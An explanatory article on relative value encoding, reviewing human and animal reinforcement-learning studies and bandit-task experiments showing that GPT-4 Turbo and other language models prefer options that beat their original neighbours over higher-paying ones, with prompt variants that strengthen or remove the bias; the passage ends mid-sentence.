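# Relative value encoding in large language models: how the alternatives around an option bias a model's choices

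## Absolute and relative value, and what studies of people and animals found

Relative value encoding means representing an outcome, wholly or partly, by how it compares with the other outcomes around it rather than by its size. Psychologists have documented it in people and several animal species. More recently, they have looked for it in large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, which some developers now also use to make decisions.

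Suppose a player has only ever seen slot machine A, which pays about $18 a play, next to a machine that pays about $15, and slot machine B, which pays about $21, next to one that pays about $24. The player must now choose between A and B. A player who values machines absolutely, by what they pay, takes B and earns $3 more per play on average. One who values them relatively takes A, because it paid more than the machine beside it while B paid less. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave language models this choice in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, using a task that Hayes and Wedell had earlier given to people.

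### The task and its terms

The absolute value of an option is its average payoff, regardless of which other options appeared with it. Statisticians call this average the expected value and calculate it by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. A machine that pays 50 cents a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 12.5 cents. The relative value of an option is how its outcomes compare with those of the options that appeared with it. Machine B has the higher absolute value, but machine A has the higher relative value.

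Researchers study the difference with bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options and can learn what they pay only from the outcomes. The options come in fixed groups, usually pairs, and each group is a learning context. During the learning phase, the groups recur in shuffled order and the player gets feedback after every choice. Partial feedback shows only the chosen option's payoff, while complete feedback also shows what the other option would have paid. In the transfer test that follows, the experimenter rearranges the options into new pairs and gives no feedback.

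The learning phase alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of player, since both learn to choose A over the $15 machine paired with it, but the transfer test can. On congruent transfer trials, such as the $24 machine against the $15 one, the option with higher relative value also pays more. On incongruent trials, such as A against B, it pays less. An agent that maximises its payoff picks the option with higher relative value on every congruent trial and on no incongruent one. Because that option often does pay more, a general preference for it is not evidence of bias. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) therefore measures relative value bias as how much more often a player chooses the option with higher relative value than a payoff-maximising agent would.

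The people in the experiments below had to remember past payoffs from one trial to the next. In the language-model experiments, the model has no memory between queries, so the experimenters write the record of past payoffs into every prompt, the text that the model receives. Even when the model picks A, its input contains every past payoff of B. Adapting to a task from information in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), is called in-context learning.

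### Range normalisation

Several formulas turn payoffs into relative values. Range normalisation places each payoff on a scale between the worst and the best in some set:

(x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the payoff, and min and max are the smallest and largest payoffs in the set. The worst payoff scores 0 and the best scores 1. A payoff's score therefore depends on which set the learner uses. Touchard and Hayes (2025), in *Can Visual Fixations Explain Context-Dependent Reinforcement Learning?*, apply the formula to all the payoffs a person has seen to get an absolute score, and to the payoffs of the current trial to get a relative one. The table shows both scores for the four machines, calculated as if each always paid its average.

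| Machine | Average payoff | Score over all four machines | Score within its own pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's neighbour | $15 | 0 | 0 |
| A | $18 | 0.33 | 1 |
| B | $21 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B's neighbour | $24 | 1 | 1 |

B scores 0.67 and A scores 0.33 when the range covers all four machines. When the range covers only each pair, A scores 1 and B scores 0, and the dollar amounts are lost. Juechems, Altun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human value learning and representation reflects rational adaptation to task demands* that with only two items, full range normalisation reduces to a label of "good" or "bad". A third option would preserve a little information about the distances between payoffs. In a group that pays $15, $18 and $24, the middle machine scores 0.33.

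A weaker form of relative coding only subtracts a reference point, such as the average of the pair. A then scores 18 − 16.5, or +1.5, and B scores 21 − 22.5, or −1.5. A still scores higher than B even though B is worth more, but the scores stay in dollars, and pairs with a larger gap between their payoffs still have a larger gap between their scores. Range normalisation also removes that difference between pairs. The human experiments examined these two adjustments in turn.

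### Experiments with people

Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, began by asking why people learn about equally well from gains and losses. A player who avoids a loss receives nothing, which counts as no reward on an absolute scale. A learner that records absolute outcomes should therefore learn less well from losses than from gains.

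Subtracting a reference point from each outcome would solve the puzzle. Palminteri and colleagues had 28 people choose between pairs of options in a brain scanner. In some pairs they could win 50 cents or nothing, and in others they could lose 50 cents or nothing. One option in each pair produced the better outcome 75% of the time, and the other did so 25% of the time. The average outcome of a losing pair is −25 cents, so if the learner subtracts that average, an outcome of zero counts as a gain of 25 cents and can reinforce the choice that led to it.

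Subtracting each pair's average should also lead people to make a mistake. The worse option in a winning pair is worth +12.5 cents on average, and the better option in a losing pair is worth −12.5 cents, but the subtraction swaps their signs. In an unannounced final test over all pairings, participants did choose the losing pair's better option more often than the winning pair's worse one when they had learned the two under complete feedback. The reversal did not appear under partial feedback. That fits the account, because a person who sees both outcomes on every trial can work out the pair's average more easily. In the brain scans, activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, which earlier work had tied to reward, also matched relative values better than absolute ones, even though the team had picked these areas with the absolute model.

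All the stakes in that experiment were the same size, so it could not show whether people also rescale. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, added a second size. In two experiments, sixty people learned about pairs with gains or losses of either €1 or 10 cents, again with odds of 75% and 25%. In the transfer test, people chose the better of the two 10-cent winners, worth 7.5 cents a play, in 71% of the choices where it appeared. They chose the worse of the two €1 winners, worth 25 cents a play, in 41%. They preferred an option worth less than a third as much, and direct comparisons between such options confirmed the reversal. Subtracting each pair's average is enough to produce this reversal, since the 10-cent option then scores +2.5 cents and the €1 option −25. The evidence for rescaling comes from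 the learning phase. After subtraction alone, the options in a 10-cent pair differ by a tenth as much as those in a €1 pair, so the better one should be much harder to pick out. People did learn somewhat less well with 10 cents at stake, but the gap was smaller than predicted by a model that left payoffs at their full size.

Bavard and colleagues also tested two ordinary explanations. The first was diminishing sensitivity to money, meaning that €1 feels less than ten times as valuable as 10 cents. A model based on this idea fit the learning phase as well as the best model did but failed on the transfer test, because diminishing sensitivity cannot make a small loss better than a small gain. The second was that people store absolute values and rescale them only when choosing. Stored absolute values would have led to correct choices when the options appeared in new pairs, but people chose incorrectly.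 The best account was a weighted mixture of absolute and relative value, with an average weight close to one half.

The purely absolute model predicted choices better over the first 40 trials of a session, and the purely relative model predicted them better over the last 40. Relative coding was also stronger in the experiment that included complete feedback, and in participants who could report afterwards that the options had come in fixed pairs, so the effect does not seem to come from inattention to the task. Participants with a higher relative weight did better in the 10-cent contexts while the pairs were fixed, but worse in the transfer test. The weight accounted for 42% of the variation between people in transfer accuracy.

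Hayes and Wedell (2023) designed the task later used to test language models. According to a summary by Hayes and colleagues (2024), participants making transfer choices tended to favor the options that had been best in their original pairs, and preferred one option to another that paid $15 more on average. The bias shrank when Hayes and Wedell instructed people to think about how much money they expected from each option, but choices still did not fully match absolute value.

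Touchard and Hayes ran an adapted version with 50 students. Eight symbols had average rewards from 15 to 36 points, in steps of three, and were grouped into four pairs of neighbouring values. Each pair appeared 30 times with complete feedback, and by the end of the learning phase participants chose the better symbol 87% of the time. On the transfer test they were right on 86% of the old pairs and 83% of the congruent new ones. Accuracy fell to 63% when both symbols had been the better one in their learning pairs, or both the worse one. On incongruent pairs it was 39% (95% confidence interval 30% to 48%), which is below chance. Someone who used only absolute values would have had no particular trouble with incongruent pairs, while someone who used only relative values would have got nearly all of them wrong and would have guessed when both symbols had been the better one in their pairs. Participants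 fell between these two patterns, as they had in the earlier experiments.

### Rats, birds and insects

Hayes and colleagues (2024) cite earlier reports of the bias in rodents, birds and insects, along with evidence that in people it holds across cultures and income levels.

In the closest comparison between species, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Lachlan Ferguson, Magdalena Soukupova and colleagues trained rats and people on closely matched tasks. *Humans and Rats*, an announcement from INCIA, the Bordeaux neuroscience institute where part of the team works, describes two fixed pairs of images, A with B and C with D. Each image had its own probability of reward, and A and C were the better images in their pairs. The rats worked for food and the people for money. When B and C were first shown together, both species preferred C.

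It is less clear how large a mistake this was, because the announcement describes the reward probabilities in two ways. In its description of the task, B is more likely to be rewarded than C, so preferring C would reduce the expected reward. Its account of the final test describes the probabilities as equivalent, in which case choosing C loses nothing and shows only that history decides between equally good options. INCIA adds that the bias led to worse choices where it conflicted with actual reward rates. The learning model that best fitted both species measures each outcome relative to the average reward of its context, which is another form of reference-point subtraction. Because rats show the bias too, it is hard to explain by language or explicit reasoning.

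### Why a relative code can help, and when it hurts

The usual defence of relative coding, which discards information about money, is that whatever encodes value has limited precision. A neuron can fire only so fast, and its firing is noisy, so a scale that covers every value the animal might meet leaves little room for the difference between two similar ones. On a single scale for the eight symbols that paid from 15 to 36 points, a gap of three points takes up one seventh of the length. If values are normalised within each pair, the same gap takes up the whole scale, and the same amount of noise causes far fewer errors. Juechems and colleagues describe a foraging animal that can tell a patch worth 5 from one worth 6 as precisely as a patch worth 20 from one worth 21.

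Relative coding works well as long as options appear with the same alternatives as before. When they are paired with new ones, a learner may choose the patch worth 6 over the patch worth 20, because 6 was the better option in its original pair and 20 the worse. Palminteri and Lebreton's (2021) review of such studies, *Context-dependent outcome encoding in human reinforcement learning*, centres on this trade-off. It argues that context dependence may be the efficient way to code outcomes but undermines the ability to generalise from them.

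If people code value relatively because it is efficient, they should code it more absolutely when they expect to compare items from different pairs. Juechems and colleagues tested this by having participants sample market prices for six items in three pairs, then advise imaginary manufacturers on which goods to make. In the first round, one group chose only within the pairs, while another also chose across them. Both groups then learned about six new items in the same way and took a surprise test that offered all possible pairs.

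The group that had met mixed pairs before was more accurate. The other group tended to prefer an item worth about 280, which had been the better of its pair, to items worth about 300 and 320, which had each been the worse of theirs. The difference between the groups was clear for the item worth 320 and borderline for the one worth 300. So relative coding in people depends at least partly on what they expect to need, and a single experience of mixed pairs was enough to shift it. The surprise in many transfer tests therefore seems important. Participants who do not know that the pairs will be mixed have little reason to prepare for it, so some choices that look irrational in the test result from what was a sensible way to learn before it.

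### Rival explanations

A person could also prefer the option that was better in its original pair without encoding any outcome relatively. The simplest such explanation is habit, where someone who picked A dozens of times during learning keeps picking it. Palminteri and colleagues had evidence against habit as the whole explanation. During learning, people chose the better option of a winning pair about as often as the better option of a losing pair. Habit alone would make the two equally attractive later, but people chose the winning pair's option more often in the final test. A mix of habit and absolute value is harder to rule out with that evidence. It would even predict a stronger reversal under complete feedback, where people had chosen the better option more consistently and so formed a stronger habit.

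Another explanation is that players value reaching a goal. A player who is trying to find the better machine gets a small internal reward for finding it, on top of the money, and credits the machine with both. This is a different psychological mechanism from range normalisation, but in a pair with complete feedback both assign 1 to the better outcome and 0 to the worse, so experiments with pairs can do little to distinguish them. Groups of three are more informative, because range normalisation gives a middling payoff a middling score and a yes-or-no signal of success does not.

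Touchard and Hayes designed their experiment to test a third explanation, based on attention. Suppose that people record payoffs at full size but keep a running total for each option instead of an average, and that they look more often at the payoff of the option they chose. They choose A often during learning and B seldom. If they take in 27 of A's payoffs and only 20 of B's, A's total is 27 × 18, or 486, and B's is 20 × 21, or 420. A wins with no relative coding at all. (The model that Touchard and Hayes fitted also lets old totals fade, which does not change the logic.)

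Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the payoffs of chosen and unchosen options at nearly the same rate when the payoffs appeared. In simulations, such an even split did not produce the reversal. The attention model with absolute values and running totals fitted best for only 2 of the 50 participants, while models that mixed relative with absolute value fitted best for 40. The eye-tracking data therefore give little support to an explanation that depends on people overlooking the unchosen payoffs, although a person can look at a number without taking it in.

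## The first test: slot machines learned in pairs, then chosen in new pairs

The people in those experiments could have forgotten what a machine paid, or never learned it. A language model can have the complete record in its input when it chooses, so any bias it shows needs another explanation. Hayes and colleagues ran the first such test in December 2023 and January 2024 on four chat models. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with Llama-2-70B and Llama-2-13B, the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion and 13 billion weights. The results describe models of that period, which are now several generations old.

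### From slot machines to text

The task is a shortened version of one from Hayes and Wedell's *Reinforcement learning in and out of context*, the human study described above. It has eight slot machines whose average payoffs rise from $15 to $36 in steps of $3. The four learning contexts pair machines with adjacent averages: $15 with $18, $21 with $24, $27 with $30, and $33 with $36. Each payoff is drawn from a normal distribution around the machine's average, with a standard deviation of $1, and rounded to whole dollars, so the $18 machine usually pays $17, $18 or $19.

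In the learning phase, each pair appears five times in shuffled order, for 20 trials in all. Hayes and colleagues used far fewer trials than the original task for people, to keep the prompts short, and narrowed the spread of the payoffs so that a few examples would be enough. Five are ample for telling apart two machines whose true averages differ by $3, because a model that averaged the five listed payoffs for each machine would rank them wrongly only a few times in a million.

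The researchers turned the task into text by describing the payoffs in words and giving each machine a random letter from A to H, with new letters in every run. They included the history of payoffs in each prompt, a method they took from Binz and Schulz (2022). *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, the paper that used this method, tested an earlier OpenAI model on classic psychology experiments and found that it beat people at a bandit task.

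In rough outline, a prompt from the sixth round opens with a description of the game and the goal of maximising the total payoff. It then lists the payoffs of both machines in each of the five completed rounds, one round per line. In round 5, for example, machine B delivered 19 dollars and machine E delivered 15. The prompt ends with the two machines now on offer, a reminder of the goal, and an instruction to state a choice without explaining the reasoning. After the model answers, the researchers draw a payoff for each of the two machines and add another line to the record.

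The transfer test keeps this format and uses the full record of 20 rounds, with nothing more added to it. The model chooses once between the machines in every possible pair, making 28 choices. Four of the pairs are the original ones, six are new congruent pairs, and six are incongruent pairs. In the other twelve, both machines were the better one in their original pairs or both were the worse one.

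This differs from the human experiment. The record gains both payoffs whichever machine the model picks, and it never shows the pick, so the model's choices don't affect anything it reads later. Each query is a separate question about a list of numbers. The learning phase measures how accuracy changes as the list grows, and the transfer test consists of 28 separate questions about one finished list.

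Hayes and colleagues ran the task 30 times with each model. They left the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, at its default, so a model could give different answers to the same prompt. They also shuffled the order in which each prompt named the two machines. A bias toward certain letters or toward the first machine named would add noise to the choices but would not systematically favour machines that had been the better option in their original pairs. Telling the models to pretend to be human made little difference.

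### Which models learned

When a pair appeared for the first time, the record held nothing about it, and the models chose at about chance level. Sometimes they refused to choose or gave an unclear answer, and the researchers discarded those trials. The discarded trials made up 2.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's responses and a smaller share for the other models they list. By a pair's fifth appearance, when the record held four earlier rounds with it, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine nearly 99% of the time, Llama-2-70B about 82%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 71%. Llama-2-13B reached 58%, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

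They analysed the transfer choices of the first two models only. A model that cannot tell which machine in a pair pays more has no local winner to prefer later, so its transfer choices would reveal little about how it represents value. This reasoning clearly applies to Llama-2-13B, but excluding GPT-3.5 Turbo was a judgement call because it performed above chance. They kept Llama-2-70B, but it still made errors on almost one in five choices between familiar pairs, so it will also make many errors on new pairs for reasons unrelated to relative value.

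### The zig-zag

Each machine appears in seven of the 28 transfer choices. Its choice rate is the number of times the model picks it, divided by seven. The two ways of valuing machines produce very different choice rates. The table shows the rates for an ideal player of each kind, assuming the relative player guesses when both machines were winners in their original pairs or both were losers.

| Average payoff | Place in its pair | Rate, absolute value only | Rate, relative value only |
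|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | worse | 0 | 0.21 |
| $18 | better | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| $21 | worse | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| $24 | better | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| $27 | worse | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| $30 | better | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| $33 | worse | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| $36 | better | 1 | 0.79 |

If a model chooses by absolute value, it picks the $15 machine in none of its seven comparisons, the $18 machine in one, and so on, so the rates rise in a straight line. If it chooses by relative value, it picks a machine that was the better of its pair over the four that were the worse of theirs, and by chance in half of the other three comparisons, for an average of 5.5 out of seven. It picks a machine that was the worse of its pair in an average of 1.5 out of seven. On a graph with the machines in order of payoff, these rates zig-zag.

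Hayes and colleagues reduce the pattern to one number, a linear contrast, which they calculate for each run:

contrast = average rate of the $21, $27 and $33 machines − average rate of the $18, $24 and $30 machines

Each machine in the first group pays $3 more than a counterpart in the second group but was the worse of its pair. A player using only absolute value chooses the two groups' machines at average rates of 4/7 and 3/7, so the contrast is 1/7, or about +0.14. For a player using only relative value, the contrast is 0.21 − 0.79, or about −0.57. The formula omits the $15 and $36 machines so that the sign of the contrast distinguishes the two kinds of player. If those machines were included, even the player using only absolute value would choose the four better-of-pair machines more often on average (4/7 against 3/7), and the contrast would be negative for both.

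The researchers then test whether the average contrast over 30 runs differs from zero. A clearly negative average is good evidence of relative value bias. An average near zero is harder to interpret because either guessing or a weak bias could produce it, whereas a payoff-maximising player scores +0.14. The choices on the six incongruent pairs help here because they show directly how often a model gave up money for the local winner.

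### Choices with the standard prompt

With the standard prompt, which lists the payoffs neutrally, GPT-4 Turbo's choices showed a clear zig-zag and a significantly negative contrast. It chose the $21 machine over the $18 machine in only 17% of runs, or about 5 of 30. It chose $27 over $24, and $33 over $30, in 13% of runs each.

GPT-4 Turbo mostly chose correctly when the payoffs differed by more. It picked $27 over $18 in 80% of runs and $33 over $18 in 90%, but $33 over $24 in only 57%. A player who used relative value alone would do as badly with a $15 difference as with a $3 one, so GPT-4 Turbo's choices must also have reflected the dollar amounts, with relative standing deciding the close cases. People also combine the two. Averaged over the six incongruent pairs, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly about 45% of the time, compared with 39% for the students Touchard and Hayes tested on machines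 with the same average payoffs. The students had to remember their payoffs and the model did not, so the similar scores may have different causes.

Llama-2-70B's results were much less clear. It chose the better-paying machine about half the time when the difference was $3 (50%, 53% and 47% in the three pairs) and 87% of the time when it was $15. Its average contrast did not differ significantly from zero.

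In the learning phase, Llama-2-70B could usually tell which of two machines paid $3 more when their payoffs stood on the same lines of the record, but not later, when the payoffs stood on different lines. This could be a sign of relative encoding, or numbers on different lines could just be harder for the model to compare, which would push its choices towards chance. Difficulty alone cannot explain GPT-4 Turbo's choices. It would leave the model right about half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo was wrong more than 80% of the time on the three closest pairs, so something in the record steered it towards the local winner.

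Hayes and colleagues state in their abstract that both models showed the bias. The evidence is firm for GPT-4 Turbo with the standard prompt, but for Llama-2-70B it is firm only with a different version of the prompt.

A perfect player would earn $174 on average over the six incongruent choices, $42 more than a player who always took the local winner. Based on the reported choice rates, GPT-4 Turbo would earn about $15 less than the perfect player, mostly because of errors on close choices, where an error loses little money. Llama-2-70B would earn about $14 less, but its errors apparently came from noise, while GPT-4 Turbo's came from a consistent preference.

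### Four changes to the prompt

The researchers repeated the task with four altered prompts. Two changed how the record presented the payoffs, and two required the model to judge the machines before choosing. The table shows how often each model chose the better-paying machine over the $18 one, which had been the better machine in its original pair.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo: $21 over $18 | GPT-4 Turbo: $27 over $18 | GPT-4 Turbo: $33 over $18 | Llama-2-70B: $21 over $18 | Llama-2-70B: $27 over $18 | Llama-2-70B: $33 over $18 |
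|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17% | 80% | 90% | 50% | 63% | 87% |
| Comparisons stated | 3% | 31% | 63% | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Payoffs on separate lines | 87% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% | 87% |
| Feelings rated first | 30% | 70% | 100% | 60% | 87% | 100% |
| Payoffs estimated first | 97% | 93% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 97% |

**Stating the comparisons.** In the comparison prompt (the Regret condition), each line of the record also gives the difference between the two payoffs. The line for round 5 would add that machine B's 19 dollars was 4 dollars more than machine E delivered. The instructions stay the same, and a reader could work out the added information by subtraction. Hayes and colleagues expected this prompt to strengthen the bias, and in both models it produced the largest bias of any condition. GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in 3% of runs. Llama-2-70B chose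 the $33 machine over the $18 one in 6 of 30 runs (20%), compared with 87% under the standard prompt. Llama's choice rates imply a loss of about $35 on the six incongruent pairs, close to the $42 that a purely relative player would lose.

This is the most dramatic result of the experiment, but it is weaker evidence about how models encode value on their own. With the standard prompt, a model has to compare the two payoffs before their relative standing can affect its choices. The comparison prompt states the comparison for it. By the end of the learning phase, the model has seen about five statements that the $18 machine paid more and about five that the $33 machine paid less, with each machine identified by its letter. It could choose wrongly just by associating the $18 machine's letter with "more". That would still mean failing to use the dollar amounts on the same lines, so the result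 matters for anyone who writes such records, but it does not establish that the model would have made the comparisons unprompted.

Another version, called Broken Contexts, weakened the grouping by listing each payoff on its own line, in the original order, without numbering the rounds. GPT-4 Turbo's bias nearly disappeared. It now chose $21 over $18 in 87% of runs, was right 80% of the time in the other two close pairs, and made no errors in the three pairs with larger differences. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a model cannot easily value machines by their context if the record no longer marks the contexts.

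Llama-2-70B's choices hardly changed with this prompt. It still picked the better-paying machine about half the time when the difference was $3. If its near-chance choices with the standard prompt had come from relative encoding that depended on the layout, this prompt should have improved them. The result fits better with a general difficulty in comparing machines across the record. However, payoffs from the same round were still next to each other, which could have preserved some of the grouping.

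The result shows that GPT-4 Turbo's bias depended partly on how the payoffs were laid out. The payoffs came from the same distributions and appeared in the same kind of sequence, but the bias changed when they were written on the same line.

**Rating feelings.** The last two prompts came from Hayes and Wedell, who had used such side tasks to direct people's attention towards relative or absolute outcomes. In the Feelings condition, the model had to rate how positive or negative it felt about each of the two machines, from 1 to 7, before choosing. This had little effect. GPT-4 Turbo chose $21 over $18 in 30% of runs instead of 17%, a difference of about four runs, which could easily be due to chance.

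Hayes and colleagues report that the ratings also followed the zig-zag, though they do not print the numbers. The machines that had beaten their neighbours got higher ratings as well as more choices. The scale ran from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive" with no dollar amounts, so any rating needed a standard for what counts as good. The models apparently based much of that standard on the neighbouring machine.

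**Estimating payoffs.** In the Expected Outcomes condition, the model had to estimate how much money it would expect from each machine before choosing, and this nearly eliminated the bias. GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in 97% of runs, and Llama-2-70B did so in 80%. Both models chose the higher-paying machine at least 80% of the time in each of the six incongruent pairs. A similar instruction had reduced the bias in people but not removed it.

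The remedy may work because these models generate an answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. Once a model has written that it expects 18 dollars from one machine and 21 from the other, it only has to pick the larger number. It has already done the hard part, which is collecting five payoffs for each machine from a list of 40.

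The Feelings condition is a useful control because the model also wrote down two numbers before it chose. Its bias remained, so writing before the answer was not enough to remove it, and what the model wrote about mattered. Estimating payoffs directs the model to the quantity that the task rewards, while rating its feelings about the machines allows their relative standing to influence the choice again.

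It also means the remedy depends on the prompt writer knowing what the model should compare. This is obvious in a game about money, but less obvious when a model must choose among suppliers or treatments on several criteria. The experiment did not test such a case.

The record always contained 40 payoffs, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in anywhere from 3% to 97% of runs, depending on the wording of the prompt. Both models could use the absolute payoffs, but whether they did depended on the format of the record and on what they had to write before answering.

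### Explanations that the design excludes

Ordinary forgetting cannot be the cause, because every payoff was in the prompt. The models may still have used some payoffs more than others. Hayes and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models, much like people, recalled the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, even when the list was in the prompt. But the rounds came in random order, so such lapses should have affected local winners and local losers alike.

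Habit can't explain the results either, because the record did not show past choices and each query was a separate interaction. By contrast, in a bandit task from *CogBench* (2024), a collection of psychology experiments for language models, the record lists only the payoffs of the machines the model chose. The model can therefore see its past choices in the record and might repeat them.

The experiment also weakens the explanation based on running totals and uneven attention, which Touchard and Hayes had tested in people. Every machine had five payoffs in the final record, so a model that added them up instead of averaging them would still rank the machines correctly. A model might give extra weight to the larger number on each line, which would raise the total of the better machine in each pair. But it would have to compare the two numbers first, which is already a form of relative processing.

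Hayes and colleagues argue less convincingly against another explanation, that players reward themselves for reaching the goal of finding the better machine. They dismiss it for language models because they assume such models have no intrinsic goals, but the experiment doesn't test this. The prompt states a goal at the start and again at the end, and a model could in principle treat the higher payoff on each line as a success and the lower one as a failure.

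The task also cannot distinguish between different forms of relative coding. The machines in every pair differ by the same $3, so subtracting the pair's average, normalising by range and counting rounds won all produce the same zig-zag. Telling them apart requires pairs with different gaps, groups of three, or machines that win most rounds but pay less on average.

### Limits of the first test

Only one of the two models tested showed the bias clearly with a neutral record. Hayes and colleagues conclude from both models' results that the effect does not depend on the particular features of either, and they call for tests on a wider range of models. All the data came from one task, with one set of payoff levels, no losses, and machines that nearly always ranked the same way within their pairs. Hayes and colleagues note these limits in their later study, which used five tasks. They did not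 test the payoff-estimation prompt again, so the evidence for it still consists of 30 runs with each of two models.

The main results also concern answers given without written reasoning, because the researchers wanted short replies they could score and told the models not to explain themselves. Chat models often behave differently when they are free to explain. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) includes sample replies from a two-machine bandit task in which the models review past payoffs before choosing. In one, Google's Gemini calculates that one machine has averaged −7 and the other −5.67, then picks the machine with the lower average to learn more about it.

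That choice can make sense when a player sees only the payoff of the machine it picks, because trying a machine is then the only way to learn about it. In Hayes and colleagues' task, the record showed both machines' payoffs in the learning phase, and the transfer test added nothing to it, so exploring had no value. A model that worked out the averages would have had no such reason to pass over the higher one. The success of the payoff-estimation prompt suggests that written reasoning would often remove the bias if the model chose to calculate averages. The experiment did not test whether a model would do so when given room to reason but no instruction about what to estimate.

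On March 26, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut down access to the version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers used, so nobody can now repeat that half of the experiment through the company's standard interface. Other researchers can still run Llama-2-70B, which is an open model, but its choices with the standard prompt were the hardest to interpret.

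## The larger test: five tasks and four models

The first test showed a clear bias in one model on one task. To see how general the bias was, Hayes and colleagues ran a much larger study in March and April 2024 and published it in 2025. They tested four chat models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 (a slightly later preview version than in the first test), Llama-2-70B, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Each model played five bandit tasks, with both the standard prompt and the comparison prompt. They ran every combination 30 times, for 1,200 runs in all.

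The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give the same answer to the same prompt. The runs still differed because each had its own sequence of payoffs and its own assignment of letters to machines.

All five tasks come from experiments with people. Their labels combine the initials of the original experimenters with the year.

| Task | Options | Learning contexts | Payoffs | Rounds per context |
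|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2018 | 8 | 4 pairs | A gain or loss of €1 or 10 cents, or nothing | 12 |
| V2023 | 4 | 2 pairs | 1 point or nothing | 30 |
| HW2023a | 8 | 4 pairs | Dollar amounts close to an average of $15 to $36 | 15 |
| BP2023 | 10 | 2 pairs and 2 triplets | Dollar amounts close to an average of $14 to $86 | 15 |
| HW2023b | 8 | 4 pairs | Either a fixed dollar amount or one of two amounts | 15 |

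B2018 is the task with small and large stakes that Bavard and colleagues gave to people. HW2023a is the slot-machine task from the first test, with three times as many rounds for each pair. The procedure otherwise stayed the same.

In the three tasks where each machine has only one or two possible payoffs, Hayes and colleagues made the payoff frequencies in the record match the true probabilities exactly. A machine that pays 1 point 40% of the time did so in 12 of its 30 rounds. So by the time of the transfer test, a model could not have seen an unlucky sample in which the worse machine had the higher average payoff.

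### Better learning, worse transfer

Averaged over all tasks and models, the comparison prompt raised the share of choices that went to the best-paying option from 0.746 to 0.815 in the learning phase and lowered it from 0.771 to 0.734 in the transfer test. Hayes and colleagues had predicted such a trade-off from studies of people, in which making the options in a group easier to compare tends to improve learning and can damage transfer.

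The average drop of less than four percentage points may understate the harm from the added comparisons, because it combines choices they should help with choices they should harm. A statement that one machine paid $3 more than its neighbour helps on every congruent trial but hurts on incongruent trials, which are a minority of the transfer test (six of the 28 pairs in HW2023a).

The comparisons improved learning mainly in the two open models, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral, especially in tasks where payoffs stayed close to an average. GPT-4 did not improve, since it was already at or near perfect accuracy by the end of the learning phase in four of the five tasks.

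Llama-2-70B was the exception to the trade-off, because the comparison prompt slightly improved its transfer accuracy as well. Its transfer accuracy was the lowest of the four models (0.641 over both prompts), so it had many mistakes to correct on choices where relative value favors the better machine. Most choices in BP2023 are of this kind. A player who knew only how each machine compared with the others in its group would choose correctly in 30 of the 35 pairs in which one machine pays more than the other, and would have to guess in the remaining five. A reliable label of "more" or "less" could therefore help a model that has trouble comparing numbers across a long record, even though the label leads to errors elsewhere.

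Writing comparisons into a record is therefore a safe way to help a model only if each option will keep appearing with the same alternatives.

### Measuring bias against an ideal agent

The contrast score from the first test works only for eight machines arranged in rising pairs, so Hayes and colleagues needed a more general measure for the five different tasks. They took all the transfer choices in which one option had higher relative value than the other and calculated how often the model chose the option with the higher relative value. They compared this rate with that of an ideal agent, which always picks the option that pays more on average. A rate above the ideal agent's counts as relative value bias.

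In HW2023a, for example, excluding the 12 pairs in which both machines had the same standing leaves 16 transfer pairs, ten congruent and six incongruent. An ideal agent therefore chooses the machine with higher relative value in 10 of 16 cases (0.625).

The four models averaged 0.721 (about 11.5 of the 16 choices) with the standard prompt and 0.926 (about 14.8) with the comparison prompt. Even if the models made no mistakes on the ten congruent pairs, these averages mean they picked the worse-paying machine in at least a quarter of the incongruent choices with the standard prompt and at least 80% with the comparison prompt. With the comparison prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral all strongly preferred the $18 machine to the $33 one.

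The ideal rate varies between tasks because the share of incongruent pairs varies. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, lists every machine's payoffs, so a reader can count the pairs. The table gives the counts and the average rates of the four models. A dagger marks a rate significantly above the ideal.

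| Task | Incongruent pairs | Ideal rate | Standard prompt | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2018 | 6 of 16 | 0.625 | 0.643 | 0.776† |
| V2023 | 1 of 4 | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.787† |
| HW2023a | 6 of 16 | 0.625 | 0.721† | 0.926† |
| BP2023 | 0 of 32 | 0.969 | 0.811 | 0.936 |
| HW2023b | 8 of 16 | 0.500 | 0.577† | 0.721† |

BP2023 has the highest ideal rate because it contains no incongruent pairs. In 30 of its 32 pairs, the machine with higher relative value pays more. In each of the other two, the best machine of one group is paired with the middle machine of a triplet, and both pay $50 on average. An ideal agent has no reason to prefer either, so it picks the one with higher relative value half the time, which gives an ideal rate of 31 out of 32, or 0.969. A model that always followed relative value would exceed this rate by only 0.031 and would lose no money. BP2023 therefore cannot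 reveal a harmful bias. The comparison prompt moved the models closer to the ideal rate in BP2023, from 0.811 to 0.936, through the same shift towards relative value that cost them money in HW2023a.

In the other four tasks, the distance from the ideal is a difference between two kinds of error:

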